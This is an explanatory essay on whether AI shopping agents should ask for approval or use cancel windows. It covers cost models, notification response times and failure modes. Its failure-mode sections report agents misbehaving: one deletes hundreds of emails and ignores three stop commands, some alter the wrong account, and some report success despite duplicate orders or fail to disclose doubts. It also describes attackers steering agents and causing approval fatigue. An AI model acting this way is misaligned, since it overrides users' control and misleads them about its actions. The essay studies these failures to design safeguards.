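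Approval didn't do well in the experiment either. Of the four versions of the software, the one Cummings and Mitchell consider closest to management by consent recommended schedule changes and left the decision to the operator. It produced the worst overall scores in the busy sessions, because operators made extra work for themselves by repeatedly asking to postpone targets. That problem has no obvious counterpart in shopping, but it shows that a detail of the display can matter more than the choice between approval and veto.

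The removed targets do have a counterpart in agent purchases. To veto the strike, an operator had to connect the box on the screen with a message that had arrived elsewhere. Maya would have to make a similar connection if the agent ordered the same headphones her sister had just given her. Nothing in the notice would look wrong, so she would have to remember the gift to catch the mistake. She would have to remember it with a prompt too, but the order wouldn't go ahead until she pressed something.

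Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, describe another difficulty with veto. Air traffic controllers who step in only when something goes wrong are in a double bind, because stepping in early is hard to justify and waiting makes the problem hard to fix. Purchases mostly avoid this problem. Maya's boot order looks the same at 2:05 as at 2:29, so she gains nothing by waiting to see how it develops.

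In all these experiments, trained operators were sitting at their screens, so they would rarely have missed a veto box because they were away. The drone results therefore compare catch rates but omit the reach rate, which makes exception look better than it would with a notice on Maya's phone. However, Maya has only one order to consider and far more than 30 seconds to do so.

Newer work on web agents hasn't separated the two designs. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) let people watch an agent on manipulative web pages and either approve or veto its actions. Hossain and colleagues report that such oversight helps people avoid manipulation but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load. Because the same people could both approve and veto, the result doesn't show which option helped.

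### Do people use a chance to cancel?

Coding agents provide some evidence, because users can interrupt them while they work. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's research. New users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rises with experience. With practice, people seem to move from approving each step towards stepping in when they see a problem.

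That is encouraging for cancel windows, but the evidence comes from people who are often at the screen and care how the work turns out. An interruption may also just add a detail the user forgot to mention. The figures don't show how many mistakes users caught or missed.

When given the choice, people usually want the agent to ask. In Yan's study, 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for spending money. Olson and Sarter's pilots also preferred approval, but in both studies the people with that preference went on to approve many things they shouldn't have. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, whether students wanted to approve an action depended more on whether it could be undone than on the stakes. If shoppers feel the same way, they may accept a cancel window for an expensive coat with free returns but still want a prompt for a cheap,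 nonrefundable ticket.

People also often leave a default in place, even when changing it takes only a minute, because they forget, put it off or assume the default is recommended. A prompt stops the purchase unless the person approves it, whereas a cancel window lets it go through unless they cancel. With a cancel window, some orders will therefore go through that Maya would have turned down if the agent had asked.

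US law has long given buyers three days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and it requires sellers to give them written notice of this right. Jeff Sovern, a law professor, surveyed sellers and found that customers seldom used it. This finding is as hard to interpret as a low cancellation rate for Amazon's automatic orders would be. People may also be more likely to cancel an agent's purchase. A customer who has talked to a salesperson and signed a contract has already decided to buy, but Maya may be seeing the agent's choice for the first time when she opens the notice, so she has more reason to object.

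The share of notices people open in time depends more on the slowest cases than on the typical delay. Suppose Maya opens half of her notices within five minutes, another 30% within half an hour, and the remaining 20% after more than two hours, because she is asleep, driving or in a meeting. With a 30-minute window, she opens 80% in time. A one-hour window wouldn't increase that share, but a window of several hours, or one that pauses at night, could cover most of the rest. A company that reports only the five-minute median would miss this. It should look at the share of notices customers open before the deadline, which it should be able to calculate from its own records.

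People can also open a notice without being ready to judge it. In the Magentic-UI sessions, most participants understood the red dot that appeared when a task needed their attention. Some resumed tasks easily, but others struggled to work out what the agent had done while they were busy elsewhere.

### Time to think, or a better moment?

A delay might improve a decision by giving people more time to think or by letting them decide at a more convenient time. The agent studies have some evidence on each.

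In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who read for longer didn't always make better decisions. Those shown the conventional prompt took 16 seconds over a typical decision and made the most mistakes. Those shown the full log took 39 seconds, but they approved more bad requests than those shown a statement of the combined effect, who took 33 seconds. The extra time seems to have helped only to the extent that people had something useful to read. The researchers didn't make anyone wait, so the experiment didn't test an enforced delay.

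*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested when an agent should ask the user to check its work. Many agents ask only at the end of a long task, when an early error may have spoiled everything after it. The study instead placed checks during the task, using a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to redo the work. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred this to checking at the end, and the tasks took 13.5% less time. Neither version forced people to wait, so the benefit came from asking at a better point. For Maya, this might mean confirming the dates of a trip before the agent compares 40 hotels. The study measured speed and preference, but not whether people missed fewer errors.

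A cancel window lets users choose when to review a purchase, so they can finish a meeting first, but it doesn't make them think about it for longer. A user might ignore the notice for 29 minutes and then read it for ten seconds. An approval prompt with a 30-minute deadline offers the same choice of when to look, so this benefit comes from the length of the deadline and doesn't justify treating silence as approval.

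An enforced wait is different because the person can't finish the purchase immediately, even if they want to. Apart from scam victims, impulse buyers are the most likely to benefit, since Maya may decide against an order even when it is correct.

To separate the effect of a delay from the effect of timing, a researcher could show some shoppers a prompt with a button that stays inactive for 20 seconds, and show others an ordinary prompt when they aren't busy. If only the second group caught more mistakes than usual, the agent should show prompts at better times rather than delay the button.

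### How to test it with shoppers

A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to run. Shoppers could use an agent on their own phones for a month, with a budget from the researchers and real deliveries. Half would get confirmation prompts and half would get cancellation notices, with identical wording and the same 30 minutes to respond. One of about 20 orders would contain a planted mistake, such as a second pair of the same headphones or unrequested insurance.

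The researchers would need to record whether each person opened the notice in time, as well as what they did next. Otherwise they couldn't tell shoppers who read the notice and missed the mistake from shoppers who didn't open it in time, and these two problems need different remedies. They should also count the good orders that weren't placed because someone didn't answer a prompt.

The study would have to be larger than most studies of agents so far. With 100 shoppers in each group and one planted mistake per person, a difference between 60% caught in one group and 45% in the other would barely be statistically significant. Planting ten mistakes per person would produce more data from fewer people, but they would learn to expect mistakes and check more carefully than they would at home.

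## When does a delay cost less than a prompt?

In a simple cost model, the cancel window costs less for a typical $200 purchase and the confirmation prompt costs less for a $5,000 one. The purchase price at which the prompt starts to cost less depends mainly on how many mistakes people catch under each design.

### What each check costs

The model estimates the average cost of checking one flagged purchase. This cost covers unwanted purchases that go through, wanted purchases that fail or arrive late, and the user's attention. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

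| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a flagged purchase is unwanted | 2% |
| L | Loss if an unwanted purchase goes through | $200 |
| V | Loss if a wanted purchase doesn't go through | $15 |
| a | Chance that the user answers the prompt in time | 80% |
| d | Catch rate at the prompt | 30% |
| s | Reach rate of the notice | 70% |
| g | Catch rate among notices the user sees | 60% |
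| w | Cost of making a wanted purchase wait | $1 |
| c | Attention cost of a prompt | $0.50 |
| n | Attention cost of a notice | $0.10 |

The two costs are:

Prompt cost = pLa(1 − d) + (1 − p)V(1 − a) + c

Delay cost = pL(1 − sg) + (1 − p)w + n

Suppose a user answers a prompt with probability a and, when answering, catches a mistake with probability d. An unwanted purchase then goes through with probability a(1 − d), and a wanted purchase fails with probability 1 − a because the user doesn't answer. With a cancel window, the user sees the notice with probability s and, having seen it, catches a mistake with probability g, so an unwanted purchase goes through with probability 1 − sg. Every wanted purchase also has to wait until the window closes.

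| | Unwanted purchases | Wanted purchases | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | $2.24 | $2.94 | $0.50 | $5.68 |
| Cancel window | $2.32 | $0.98 | $0.10 | $3.40 |
| No check | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |

The window lets through slightly more unwanted purchases than the prompt (58% against 56%), but it costs less because it loses fewer wanted ones. Maya wants 98% of the flagged purchases, and the prompt blocks one in five wanted purchases because she doesn't answer in time.

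With these numbers, the prompt also costs more than no check at all. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a rule for avoiding such prompts. An agent should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the outcome by more than the question costs the user. They tested the rule on two guessing games, flight choices and simulated shopping with vague requests, at various costs per question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the simulated users always answered, so the rule doesn't include the cost of an unanswered prompt, which is the largest part of the prompt's cost here.

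Research on pension enrolment supports letting the purchase go ahead by default when nearly everyone wants it. Carroll, Choi and colleagues conclude in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that a default works well when a large majority would choose the same option, while a compulsory choice is better when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate. Maya might procrastinate too if she sees a notice, plans to cancel later and misses the deadline. In the model, this is a missed mistake, so it lowers g.

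The model leaves out good purchases that the user wrongly rejects. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people rejected 8% to 14% of the good requests, depending on the display. A rate of 8% would add $0.94 to the prompt's cost and $0.82 to the window's, so the omission has little effect on the comparison if people are equally likely to reject good purchases under both designs.

### When is the prompt cheaper?

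Suppose the agent wants to buy a $5,000 camera and Maya reads the prompt much more carefully at that price, raising its catch rate to 80%. The prompt now costs $19.44 and the window costs $59.08.

This result requires both changes. If the loss rises to $5,000 but Maya still catches only 30% of mistakes at the prompt, the costs are almost equal, at $59.44 for the prompt and $59.08 for the window. If she catches 80% but the loss stays at $200, the window is cheaper, at $3.40 against $4.08 for the prompt.

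The camera example may overstate the window's cost, because Maya would probably read a notice about $5,000 more carefully too. If she catches 80% of mistakes in the notices she sees, the window's cost falls to $45.08, which is still more than twice the prompt's.

The $200 example unfairly favors the delay because it assumes that people catch 60% of mistakes in a notice but only 30% in a prompt. No evidence shows such a difference. If the two messages have the same wording, equal catch rates are a more natural starting assumption. With the other inputs unchanged, the prompt then becomes cheaper once the loss passes a threshold between $390 and $590, whatever the catch rate. This range is narrow because most of the prompt's advantage comes from its silence default, which stops the 20% of unwanted purchases that Maya doesn't answer about, however carefully she reads the others.

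If the window and the prompt each catch only 30% of unwanted purchases, the cheapest option for a $200 purchase is to buy immediately, which costs $4.00 compared with $4.24 for the window. With the model's other inputs unchanged, a window is worth having at $200 only if people see and stop more than 27% of unwanted purchases.

### Which inputs matter most?

The next table changes one input at a time in the $200 example and shows when the prompt costs as little as the window. The last column gives the closest available measurements.

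| Input | Starting value | Value at which the costs are equal | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchases (p) | 2% | 40% | None known |
| Loss from an unwanted purchase (L) | $200 | $5,900 | The price is known, but not how often refunds reduce the loss |
| Loss from a failed purchase (V) | $15 | $3.37 | None known |
| Prompts answered in time (a) | 80% | 99% | None known for purchases |
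| Catch rate at the prompt (d) | 30% | Never | 14% to 76% in tests with other agents |
| Reach rate (s) | 70% | Never | 76% of ordinary phone notifications within an hour |
| Catch rate for notices seen (g) | 60% | Never | None known |
| Cost of waiting (w) | $1 | $3.33 | None known |
| Attention cost of a prompt (c) | $0.50 | Never | 8 to 39 seconds of reading |
| Attention cost of a notice (n) | $0.10 | $2.38 | None known |

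At $200, the prompt costs more than the delay even if the user catches every mistake, because unanswered prompts and attention alone cost $3.44. The catch rate matters more as the loss rises, and at $500 the prompt is cheaper if users catch more than 57% of mistakes. Yan's participants, who approved every action individually, stopped 60%, so small differences in the catch rate could decide which design is better for purchases of this size.

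The choice between a delay and a prompt depends partly on V, the value of a missed purchase. If Maya can order the same boots tomorrow at the same price, a failed order might only annoy her for a minute. When V is below $3.37, the prompt costs less than the delay, even for a $200 purchase. If the boots are the last pair in her size, V could be far more than $15. An agent could estimate V from the stock level and how long the price has been stable.

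Designers can also try to get more prompts answered. At the company that Carroll and colleagues studied, new employees had 30 days to say whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only 5% failed to return the form. Staff reminded those who were late, and the form came with others that the law required. If reminders raised the answer rate for a purchase prompt to 95%, the prompt would cost $3.90 before counting the reminders, which is a large improvement but still more than the window's $3.40.

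### What is attention worth?

Reading time underestimates the attention cost of a prompt because it leaves out the interruption. Participants in Yan's study spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, worth about 7 cents a prompt at $30 an hour. Hossain and colleagues' display of an action's combined effect took 33 seconds to read, worth about 28 cents. The model's 50 cents is higher than both, which leaves some allowance for the interruption.

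The longer display helped people catch more mistakes than the conventional prompt did, but it isn't an obvious improvement for a $200 purchase. At the catch rates from the experiment, it would save $0.99 in unwanted purchases. The extra reading would cost $0.14 and the extra rejections of good purchases $0.69, leaving a gain of $0.16. The difference in rejections could also be due to chance. For a $5,000 purchase, the same display would save almost $25 in unwanted purchases, so it would be well worth reading.

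Some questions also deserve more of the user's attention than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent one point for each question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if the agent could have avoided asking it. When human judges compared two conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort. By this measure, asking Maya to confirm a shoe size she has already given would score higher than asking whether she minds a different colour.

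Zhang and colleagues then limited agents to between one and three questions per task. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores. The users were simulated. The limit also didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so the results are more relevant to clarifying questions than to payment prompts.

They also calculate how much a person would have to value their attention to prefer the agent that asks less, rather than assuming that everyone values it equally. We can do the same here. For a $1,000 purchase with a 60% catch rate under both designs, the window is cheaper for anyone who would pay more than $3.34 to avoid a prompt.

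How much a prompt disrupts the user also depends on what they are doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes a system that estimates this disruption from the user's calendar, software and background noise. It sends an alert only if the benefit of seeing the message sooner outweighs the disruption. It can also combine several messages into one alert. An agent that uses cancel windows could do the same, sending one notice at 6 p.m. for four small orders, as long as the user still had time to cancel each one.

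### How long should the window be?

A longer window gives Maya more time to see the notice but delays every purchase she wants. Suppose people who haven't seen a notice come across it at a steady rate of m per hour. The reach rate after T hours is then s = 1 − exp(−mT), which rises quickly at first, then levels off. Suppose also that waiting costs k per hour, so w = kT.

Keeping the window open longer reduces the expected loss by pLgm × exp(−mT) per hour, because more people see the notice and stop an unwanted purchase. It adds (1 − p)k per hour in waiting costs. The best time to close the window is when these are equal:

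T = (1/m) ln[pLgm / ((1 − p)k)]

If m is 0.5 and waiting costs $0.10 an hour, the best window is about 5 hours for a $200 loss and 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, for a $20 loss. Doubling the loss adds about 1.4 hours, so even a very expensive purchase doesn't need an extremely long window. The 5-hour window costs $2.39 in total, compared with $3.40 in the first example. That example included $1 for waiting, which would be ten hours at this rate.

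The formula doesn't include the attention cost of the notice, so it can produce a window that isn't worth having. For the $20 purchase, the 24-minute window saves less than half a cent after waiting costs, while the notice costs 10 cents. A window saves more than the notice costs only when the loss is more than about $39.

Real people don't see notifications at a steady rate. *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (Heinisch, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports how long 18 people took to open the relevant app after 40,290 notifications. The cost column below applies those response times to a $200 purchase, with the same catch rate and waiting cost as before.

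| Window | Share opened in the study | Share the formula assumes | Cost using the study's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 54% | 4% | $2.80 |
| 1 hour | 76% | 39% | $2.38 |
| 24 hours | 94% | Almost 100% | $4.20 |

People opened most notifications much sooner than the formula assumes but left some for more than a day, so a one-hour window works well. A 5-hour window could cost at most 4 cents less than a one-hour window, even if it reached as many people as a full day would, and it could cost 39 cents more. A 24-hour window costs more than having no check, unless waiting costs almost nothing, as when a warehouse is closed.

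These participants all worked at universities, and most of their notifications came from messaging apps. They may be slower to open a notice from a shopping agent. They also varied widely, with one opening 87% of notifications within an hour and another only 32%. A one-hour window on a $200 purchase would cost the faster person $2.11 and the slower one $3.42. An agent should therefore learn how quickly its own user responds instead of relying on an average.

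The length of the window also depends on the channel used to send the notice. *NotiMind* (2017) cites research in which the median weekend response time was 3.5 minutes for messaging apps and 27.7 minutes for email. If those medians applied to purchase notices, the formula would give a window of 29 minutes for a messaging app and 2.4 hours for email.

Sending notices at better moments can also help. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) describes a test with over 680,000 users of Yahoo's services, in which better timing cut the mean response time from 54 minutes to 27. If a phone holds back a notice until its owner is free, the purchase's delay has to include that time, but it may be short. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, found that busy periods averaged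 43 seconds among 113 people working at their computers.

### What changes if the user can skip the wait?

Achloptas and Horvitz studied how long a computer should wait before showing a message to a busy person. They used the same type of curve for the chance that the person becomes free. But if the harm from waiting rises steadily, they found it best either to interrupt at once or to wait until the person is free, however long that takes. A fixed maximum wait makes sense only if the harm rises sharply at some point.

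Their wait ends as soon as the person is free, whereas the window formula describes an ordinary cancel window, which stays open until the deadline.

A "buy now" button makes the cancel window work more like their model. If Maya always presses the button when she sees an order she wants, the agent keeps waiting only when she hasn't seen the notice. The costs and benefits of a longer window then shrink at the same rate, so the formula no longer gives a best length. For a $200 purchase with the same inputs, the agent should wait for as long as it takes Maya to respond. This would cost $1.90, compared with $2.39 for the 5-hour window without a button.

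Waiting indefinitely for an answer amounts to a prompt with no deadline. This is the best design only if waiting never costs more than $0.10 an hour and Maya eventually looks. But the cost of waiting usually jumps when a sale ends, the last pair sells or the warehouse's cut-off passes, so the agent should close the window shortly before the next such moment. If a sale ends at midnight, a window that closes at 11:45 p.m. is better than one that always lasts five hours.

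### How the inputs affect each other

The model's inputs are assumed to be independent, but each check can become less effective as more are added. In *AttenTrack* (2025), notification overload accounted for 30% of the reasons for clearing notifications. If extra notices cut the reach rate from 70% to 50% and the catch rate from 60% to 40%, the window in the $200 example would cost $4.28, more than buying without a check.

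Prompts may have the same problem. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 checks, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked all 125 of a coding agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the remaining actions went unchecked. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it needs testing with real people. In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts didn't catch more mistakes.

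Even a little fatigue could be expensive. If an extra prompt about socks makes Maya one percentage point less likely to catch a mistake in a $5,000 purchase, it adds $0.80 to the expected cost of that purchase, which is more than the $0.50 worth of attention the prompt takes.

Refunds make both prompts and windows less useful because they reduce the loss from an unwanted purchase. Suppose Maya has an 80% chance of being able to return an unwanted $200 pair of boots for $10 in postage, and a 20% chance of losing the full price. Her expected loss is then $48 instead of $200. The prompt costs $3.98, the window $1.64 and no check $0.96. With the original inputs, a window is cheaper than no check only when the expected loss, L, is above about $129, so many returnable purchases don't need either design.

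The loss can be larger than the price if other purchases depend on the first. If the agent books a flight for the wrong weekend and then a matching hotel, Maya may lose the price of both. Zhou and colleagues' model for placing checks accounts for this by including the time needed to redo every step after an error. In one of their examples, the agent does two steps, each 85% reliable, before asking the user to check both, because an extra check would take more time than it saves. For the trip, though, it would make sense to let Maya check the flight before the agent pays for the hotel.

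Fraud breaks the independence assumption most seriously, because the fraudster can choose what to buy and when. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue. Attackers could also keep each purchase below the amount that triggers a check. Ten unwanted purchases of $120 would each fall below the $129 threshold but could together cost Maya $1,200, so the agent needs a running total like the one in Singapore's transfer rule.

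A delay window is much riskier than a prompt when the user is asleep. Suppose a fake shop gets the agent to place an order at 3 a.m., when Maya has only a 20% chance of seeing either message before its deadline. With the original catch rates, the prompt lets through 14% of such purchases and the window lets through 88%. An average reach rate of 70% would hide this risk, so a designer should estimate the inputs separately for unfamiliar sellers and for the hours when the user is usually asleep.

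## How does a cancel window fail, and what can repair it?

A cancel window fails to stop an unwanted purchase if the system doesn't flag it, the notice doesn't reach the person in time, the person doesn't spot the mistake, or the cancellation doesn't reach anyone who can still stop the order. The most general repair is to require approval whenever the person hasn't opened the notice, which makes the window partly a confirmation prompt.

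### Purchases that the check never flags

Risk rules flag unusual activity, but a mistaken purchase can look normal. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, but the lookup tool returned only one of them. When it returned the wrong customer, 13 older models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The tool gave no sign that a second customer existed, so a risk rule would have had nothing to detect either.

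Maya's agent could make the same mistake if she had two saved addresses, one of them her old flat. The boots, price and shop would be right, but the address would be wrong. To repair this, the tool should report how many records match, so that a second match can trigger a flag. In a simpler test by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models always looked up a second match when the search result showed there was one, and never went ahead without asking.

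The check can also use an outdated limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A payment service should check the limit again just before it commits the money, and recheck every pending purchase when the user lowers the limit.

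### Notices hidden by a flood of email

Fraudsters sometimes bury a purchase notice by signing the victim up for huge numbers of mailing lists. *Subscription Bombing* (Payer and Wüest, 2026) studied 24 such attacks on employees of European companies. The attacks averaged 1,957 emails each, in inboxes that normally received fewer than ten an hour. In a separate case from 2024, a victim found, among the unwanted emails, the confirmation for an iPhone that fraudsters had bought. The University of Aberdeen's *Email Bombs* describes a flood that hid two notices, one about a changed delivery address and one about a games console. *Week 6* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, reports a rise in these attacks.

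An emailed cancellation notice would be just as easy to hide. At one second each, Maya would need 33 minutes to scan 1,957 subject lines, so a 30-minute window would close before she finished. Spam filters often let the flood emails through because they come from real companies. A flood can also make the mail server reject legitimate messages, so the notice may never arrive.

A better channel is an app that shows every pending purchase and accepts messages only from the payment service. The NCSC advises victims to check their important accounts directly, and the app would make that quick. Text messages are a weaker backup because criminals also sell services that flood a phone with them. The app's main drawback is that Maya has to install it and leave its notifications on, which she is less likely to do if it also sends her advertising.

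The payment service can also require approval for any purchase made soon after someone changes the delivery address or contact details. This would have helped in the Aberdeen case, as long as the thieves couldn't have given the approval themselves. It would rarely interrupt honest customers, because they don't change their address often.

### When the agent manages the inbox

An agent can hide a notice even when no fraudster is involved. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for her permission before deleting any. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation and in doing so lost the instruction to wait. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw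 AI Agent* (2026). Three times, Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer.

An agent like this could archive Maya's purchase notice as clutter before she saw it. If she tried to cancel by messaging the agent, it could ignore her message. The payment service should therefore send the notice, time the cancel window and process the cancellation itself, and the agent shouldn't be able to change any of these.

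It's also risky to rely on the agent to mention its doubts. Zhao and colleagues told 13 older models that they could undo an action and gave them a tool to do it. Models that had been cautious became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted even though the search had counted a second match, and 11 of those told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

Bank alerts are a useful backup. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance and turn on real-time updates for that account. The agent can't rewrite an alert from the bank, but it could hide one that arrives in an inbox it manages. The alert may also arrive only after the payment has started, and it is unlikely to show that the agent ordered boots in the wrong size.

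### When the person can't respond in time

Even when nobody has hidden the notice, Maya can miss it because she is asleep, on a plane or busy. The repairs below all give her a better chance of seeing it.

| Repair | When it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start the clock when the phone receives the notice | The phone is off or has no signal | The phone may receive it while she is asleep |
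| Start the clock when she opens the notice | She hasn't looked, for any reason | If she never opens it, the purchase never happens |
| Pause the clock at night | She is asleep | Orders placed in the evening wait until morning |
| Send a reminder halfway through | She missed the first notice or swiped it away | It adds another message |
| Let a second person cancel | Maya is unreachable | That person sees her purchases and may cancel ones she wants |

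Pausing the cancel window overnight costs little for most goods. If the agent finds the boots at 11 p.m. and the 30-minute clock starts at 8 a.m., the purchase waits nine and a half hours, which costs 95 cents at the cost model's rate of ten cents an hour. The agent would need another plan for a sale that ends at midnight. The pause does nothing against email floods, since 80% of the attacks that Payer and Wüest studied began in the morning and none began between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.

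Reminders should go only to people who haven't opened the first notice, so that the others don't get a second message for nothing.

Suppose Maya opens 70% of notices in time and her partner opens 60%. If their chances are independent, at least one of them opens 88% in time. They probably sleep at the same time, though, so the gain would be smaller at night. Each might also assume the other is checking. Her partner could recognise a fake shop but might not know which boots she wanted, so a second person is most useful for large payments to unfamiliar sellers.

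To start the cancel window when the notice is delivered, the service needs evidence that the notice arrived. A link that the recipient clicks works for newsletters, as Payer and Wüest note, but an agent with access to the inbox could click it too. The service has better evidence if Maya opens the notice in an app she unlocks with her fingerprint.

Maya also has to be able to judge the purchase from the notice. In the tests with two similar customers, the newest models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. In ten of those cases the user had replied, but the reply didn't make clear which customer was meant. A notice that says "Deliver to your saved address" would be just as unclear if Maya has two saved addresses, so it should name the street.

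### When a cancellation arrives too late

If the agent has already placed the order, Maya's cancellation also depends on the shop. On Amazon's British marketplace, buyers have 30 minutes to cancel an order from an independent seller themselves, according to Amazon's *Order cancellations*. After that, they can only ask the seller to cancel it. Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders* tells customers to refuse or return a parcel from Amazon if they can no longer change the order. For orders through its Buy with Prime service, Amazon's *Steps to Cancel Orders* warns that a request doesn't guarantee cancellation.

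*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that software on the user's side can't remove this limit. The agent should therefore close its own window before the shop's closes. If the shop allows 30 minutes, a 25-minute window leaves five minutes to send the cancellation and get a confirmation.

The agent should also use the shop's official cancellation route. If a buyer on Amazon's British marketplace asks to cancel in an ordinary message, the cancellation counts against the seller, who then has a reason to delay. Sellers there can't cancel just part of an order, so it makes sense to order a flagged item separately, even if that sometimes means paying postage twice.

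Subscriptions can be harder to cancel. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on cancellation pages that offer a discount or a one-month pause before letting the customer cancel. An agent passes only if it cancels the subscription, reveals no more than it should in the exit survey, and honestly reports what happened. If Maya's agent accepted the pause and reported a cancellation, she would find out only when the charges resumed. When a seller makes cancelling difficult, it's safer to hold the order until the window closes than to buy first and cancel later.

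### When the agent orders again

After Maya cancels the boots, the agent still has an unfinished instruction to buy boots. It may order another pair from a different shop, or order the same pair again if it has no record of the cancellation.

An agent can also order twice because it doesn't know what happened to the first order. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services that sometimes failed to reply. If the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. If the request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. An order waiting in a cancel window could mislead an agent in the same way, because the shop has no record of it yet.

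The usual repair is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request. When every service in Li's test accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But the keys work only if the shop supports them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 12 tasks. Only three of the tasks used services that recognised the keys, and the keys cut duplicates only from 53% of trials to 45%. The payment service should therefore keep its own list of orders and tell the agent clearly when one is pending. Maya can't count on the agent to report a duplicate, because Li's agents reported success in 90% of the runs that produced one.

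An idempotency key doesn't stop a new order after a cancellation, since the new order has a new key. To stop that order, the payment service needs to block similar items, including those from other shops. But it might also block the right size after Maya cancels the wrong one. Two cancel buttons would help, one for "find another pair" and one for "stop looking". If she chooses the second, any similar order in the next week could require her approval. She would sometimes have to approve things she does want, though rarely if few cancellations are followed by a similar order.

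### Purchases that depend on a pending one

An agent can do other work while one purchase waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recommends this for approvals, so that one risky action doesn't hold up the rest. But the other work may include buying things that are useless without the pending purchase.

Suppose the agent finds a $400 flight at 2:00 and gives Maya until 6:00 to cancel. At 2:05 it books a nonrefundable $300 hotel room for the same dates. The hotel is an ordinary purchase, so no rule flags it. At 5:00 Maya notices that the dates are wrong and cancels the flight, but she has already paid for the hotel.

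The agent should treat the trip as a single $700 purchase, with one notice and one deadline. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups actions in this way. In its example, the system reserves a flight, a hotel and a car immediately because it can undo those bookings, but holds back the confirmation email until the whole group is settled. If one booking fails, the system cancels the others, undoing each before any it depends on. *Cordon* (2026) also holds back outside actions and checks them together before releasing any. For Maya's trip, the agent could reserve a refundable room straight away, or wait until the window closes to book the nonrefundable one, though the price may rise in the meantime.

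In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. This depends on someone labelling each action correctly. If someone labels a non-refundable hotel as refundable, the agent will book it too early. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can make up for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group.

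The label can also depend on where the agent buys. For tickets bought directly from the airline at least seven days before departure, US airlines must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or refund a ticket cancelled within 24 hours of booking, according to SmarterTravel. Travel agencies can usually void a ticket until the end of the next business day, but they don't have to, as Pestronk explains in Travel Weekly. The airline may not be able to help much with an agency ticket either, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. An agent that needs the 24-hour window should therefore book with the airline, even if an agency is slightly cheaper.

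### Too many purchases waiting at once

Frequent cancellation notices can cause notification fatigue, just as frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, but the result is worse. If Maya reads only five of 20 cancellation notices, the other 15 purchases go through, including any she would have cancelled, whereas unanswered confirmation prompts would have stopped them.

To limit the damage, a spending cap should cover everything the agent has bought or queued since the user last opened a notice. If Maya's cap is $500, that is then the most she can lose by not looking. If the cap covered only purchases still waiting in one-hour windows and she lost her phone for a day, another $500 could go through every hour, or $12,000 in total. The separate bank account that Kiplinger describes enforces a similar limit from outside, since the agent can't spend more than the balance.

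The cap will sometimes stop purchases she wants, especially before Christmas. When the agent reaches the cap, it should hold the next purchase and ask for her approval in a single message that lists everything still pending.

### A window that turns into a prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if the user doesn't respond to an approval request. A cancel window can do the same for people who haven't seen the notice, while still treating silence as permission from those who have. This makes it a hybrid of the two designs. For Maya's $180 boots, with a one-hour window, it could work like this:

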